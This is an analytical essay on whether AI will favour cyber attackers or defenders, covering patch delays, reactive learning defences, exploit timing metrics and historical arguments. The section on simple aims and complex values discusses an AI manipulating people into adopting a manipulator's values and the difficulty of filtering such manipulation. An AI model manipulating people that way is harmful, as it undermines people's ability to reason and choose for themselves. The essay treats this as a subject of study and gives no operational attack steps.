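Faster exploit development does the most harm to businesses that update slowly. Suppose a business installs updates once every 30 days, so a new patch waits between 0 and 30 days. If attackers need 20 days to turn a patch into an exploit, the business is exposed for an average of 1.7 days per patch. If they need one day, the average rises to 14 days. For a business that updates weekly, the same change raises the average from zero to about 2.6 days.

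Murphy and Stone call companies with old software, few security staff and slow updates "trailing-edge organizations". They cite a UK government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 per cent had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password. Some businesses without a written policy may still update quickly, so the 32 per cent figure probably overstates the problem a little.

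Murphy and Stone argue that this neglect was often a reasonable gamble, because there were far more vulnerable companies than skilled attackers. Like Zhuo and colleagues, they expect cheap AI labour to change that. They also say that these companies tend to spend more on security only after an attack has succeeded. Companies that do not spend will not benefit from the later stage Garfinkel and Dafoe describe, in which more spending favours defenders.

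Organisations that are slow to patch do not have to do all the work themselves. A company that moves its email and files to a large provider gets the provider's patches without installing anything, and software makers can send out updates automatically. Murphy and Stone accept that some of the largest companies' investment reaches their customers this way, but point out that many organisations also run custom software and equipment that nobody else will patch for them.

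### A defence that learns from past attacks

Reacting to attacks can work nearly as well as planning ahead. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) compares a defender who learns only from past attacks with one who knows the whole system in advance but has to choose a fixed defence.

Their model represents a system as a network of steps that an attacker can take, such as moving from a web server to the database behind it. The defender divides a budget among the steps. Each unit spent on a step raises the attacker's cost of using it, but by less if the step is hard to defend. The attacker sees this division, chooses a route and collects a reward for each point reached. The defender then sees the route and can move the budget before the next attack.

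The learning defender starts with no knowledge of the network. After each attack, it shifts some of the budget towards the steps the attacker used, taking every earlier attack into account. A defender who moved everything to the latest point of attack would be as easy to exploit as the one who keeps switching doors in the two-door game. Barth and colleagues proved that after T attacks, the attacker's average profit exceeds what it would have been against the best fixed defence by at most

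$$B\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{2T}} + \frac{B(\ln n + c)}{T}$$

where n is the number of steps in the network and c is a constant that depends on how hard they are to defend. With 50 steps and c equal to 1, the limit is 93 per cent of the budget after 10 attacks, which is hardly a guarantee at all. After 1,000 attacks it is about 5 per cent.

The learning defender can also do better than a planner who misjudges what attackers want. Suppose a company has ten servers that look equally important, but only one holds anything an attacker can sell. A planner who can't identify that server has to spread the budget evenly, so the valuable server gets a tenth. A defender who watches the attacks soon learns which server to protect.

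The result depends on several assumptions:

- No single attack is catastrophic, so the defender survives to use what it has learned.
- The defender can move the budget from one place to another without loss.
- The defender can see which route each attack took.
- The attacker's cost rises in proportion to what the defender spends, so no step is ever completely secure.

Barth and colleagues justify the last assumption by citing Rescorla's suggestion that people find flaws at a roughly constant rate. The assumption makes sense for a manager dividing a yearly budget, but less sense for a single patch, which either blocks an attack or does not.

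The other assumptions fit some organisations much better than others. A bank that loses a little money to card fraud every day can see what happened and adjust. A small company that updates once a month cannot easily move its budget, and an attacker who takes over its whole network in minutes may leave it no chance to adjust. Automated attacks can hit hundreds of organisations before any of them can react. The others can still benefit if the first victims share what they learn, so reporting attacks quickly may matter more as attacks get faster.

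### Simple aims and complex values

Wei Dai, who doubted that red teams could secure an advanced AI system, has also argued that a difference in goals can give one side an advantage. His main example is AI manipulating people. A manipulator can easily test for success by checking whether the target has accepted the intended values or started acting in the manipulator's interest. A system that protects people has to distinguish manipulation from useful information and honest discussion, and it has no such test for doing so.

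Dai sees a further advantage for people with a simple, fixed aim, who can have their AI block every message that might change their minds. People who are unsure about moral questions and want to keep learning would have to give up something they value to do this.

False positives make the defender's job harder. Suppose 10 out of every 10,000 messages are manipulative, and a filter catches 9 of them but also blocks 1 per cent of the rest. The filter then blocks about 100 honest messages, or about 11 for every manipulative one it stops. The manipulator loses very little when a message fails.

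Critics reply that people, unlike image classifiers, can reason carefully and notice when a conclusion conflicts with their intuitions. Dai agrees that this often protects people from each other, but doubts that it would protect them from a much more powerful persuader, because reasoning and intuition can both be wrong in the same direction. Another reply is that people should try to prevent such contests, for example through agreements, instead of relying on a technical defence to win them.

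There is some evidence that manipulators want to work on a large scale. Riley describes a commercial contractor using Google's Gemini models to help build a platform for running more than 100,000 social media accounts. But the number of accounts doesn't show how many people change their minds, so Dai's central claim about persuasion remains largely untested.

The argument also has limits outside persuasion. A spammer's message has to sell something and altered malware has to keep working, so attackers have constraints too. Defenders can sometimes choose a simple aim, such as removing an agent's ability to send email.

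The law restricts defenders more than attackers in some ways. A bank cannot break into a criminal's server to look for stolen data, and privacy rules may limit how closely it watches its own staff. But the law is also one of the defender's main advantages. Murphy and Stone say the threat of prison probably deters many attacks that would otherwise be profitable, and that investigators often identify attackers through human habits such as reusing code. AI may remove some of these clues if it does more of the attackers' work.

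### Do both sides need the same abilities?

Chris van Merwijk, who writes about AI safety, has proposed as a rough, unproven rule that a defensive AI needs broadly all the abilities of the AI it defends against. One of his analogies is that hackers and computer security specialists need much the same knowledge of computer systems. If he is right, nobody can rely on weak, harmless AI to protect against strong, dangerous AI.

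In software security, finding a flaw is the first step in both exploiting and fixing it, and Carlini and colleagues observed that models that get better at patching also get better at attacking. Attackers have also adopted tools designed for defenders. Markovic reports that the FBI issued an alert in November about ARTEX, an open-source program for testing an organisation's own security. Attackers had used it since at least August against targets in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors.

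Van Merwijk himself mentions the important exception that developers can prove a program is free of certain kinds of flaw, which requires different skills from finding and exploiting one. Many ordinary defences are also exceptions, because a company needs no hacking ability to install an update, limit the number of queries or remove an unused function. The thesis is more convincing for a defender who has to find weaknesses in an existing system than for one who can redesign it.

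Even when both sides need the same abilities, one may be better placed to use them. A defender and an attacker could use the same model to study the same patch, but the attacker would still win if the patch took a month to reach users.

### Does the balance ever change?

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok doubts that AI will greatly favour attackers or defenders, because earlier technologies seem not to have done so. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither taken over the internet nor disappeared. War deaths per capita varied greatly between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-term trend, even though weapons changed from swords to aircraft. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell about a million-fold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks.

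His tentative explanation is that most attackers are also defenders. An invading army has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to protect their own computers. The operator of exploit_agent, for example, left a server open to outsiders, which is how Google learned about the system. The server also held scripts for removing other attackers' footholds from websites the operator had broken into. But a criminal gang usually has much less to protect than a hospital, so a change that makes attacks easier can still hurt the hospital far more.

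Critics object that deaths in war do not measure the balance between attack and defence, because they also depend on politics, alliances and how often leaders choose to fight. That balance shifted towards attackers when cannons could break castles, and back towards defenders in the First World War with machine guns and barbed wire. Losses from cyberattacks are a poor measure for the same reason. If attacks became ten times cheaper and defenders responded by spending ten times as much, losses might stay the same even though the balance had shifted a great deal. Tabarrok notes that the US military's cybersecurity budget grew about 4 per cent a year from 1980 to 2020, which is consistent with either a stable balance or growing pressure on defenders.

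Another objection is that the balance between attackers and defenders depends on who is attacking whom and why, so there is no single balance to measure. AI might make Google harder to attack and a small manufacturer much easier, and an average over both would show little change. Tabarrok's history is a good reason to doubt predictions that one side will win everywhere, but a particular defender can take much less reassurance from it.

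### Measuring who is winning

Anthropic expects a turbulent period followed by a lasting advantage for defenders, and cites the history of fuzzers as a precedent. The company has an interest in this forecast because it sells AI models, and a long-term benefit to defenders is a reason to keep building them. The forecast is consistent with Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which more searching helps attackers first and defenders later. Neither their model nor the history of fuzzing gives a good estimate of how long the first stage will last, and the patch experiments suggest that better AI models also speed up attacks on flaws that defenders have already fixed.

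The Zero Day Clock project tries to measure the contest by recording the time from a flaw's public disclosure to the first detected attack. IT Brief UK reports that in July 2026 the first detected attack came an average of 8 hours before disclosure, compared with 21.5 days after it in 2025 and almost two months after it in 2024.

The average can mislead here. If attackers exploit nine flaws 10 days after disclosure and a tenth flaw 93 days before it, the average is about −7 hours, although defenders had ten days' warning for nine of the ten. The measure also leaves out flaws that nobody exploits. Attackers may also be acting sooner because keeping an exploit in reserve has become riskier. According to the same article, someone else is now more likely to find and fix the flaw in the meantime.

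Counts of attacks have a different weakness because they leave out attacks that a patch prevented and the damage that successful ones did. Markovic reports Google's finding that disclosures and exploits both nearly doubled between January and August 2026, but neither figure includes this information. If both grew at the same rate, the share of flaws that attackers exploited hardly changed, but defenders had nearly twice as many exploits to deal with.

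The offence-defence balance compares what each side has to spend, so prices would come closer to measuring it. Epoch AI's figure of roughly $1,000 per exploit covers one kind of attack on one browser. A ratio would also require an estimate of what it would cost Mozilla to deliver each fix before an attacker could use it.
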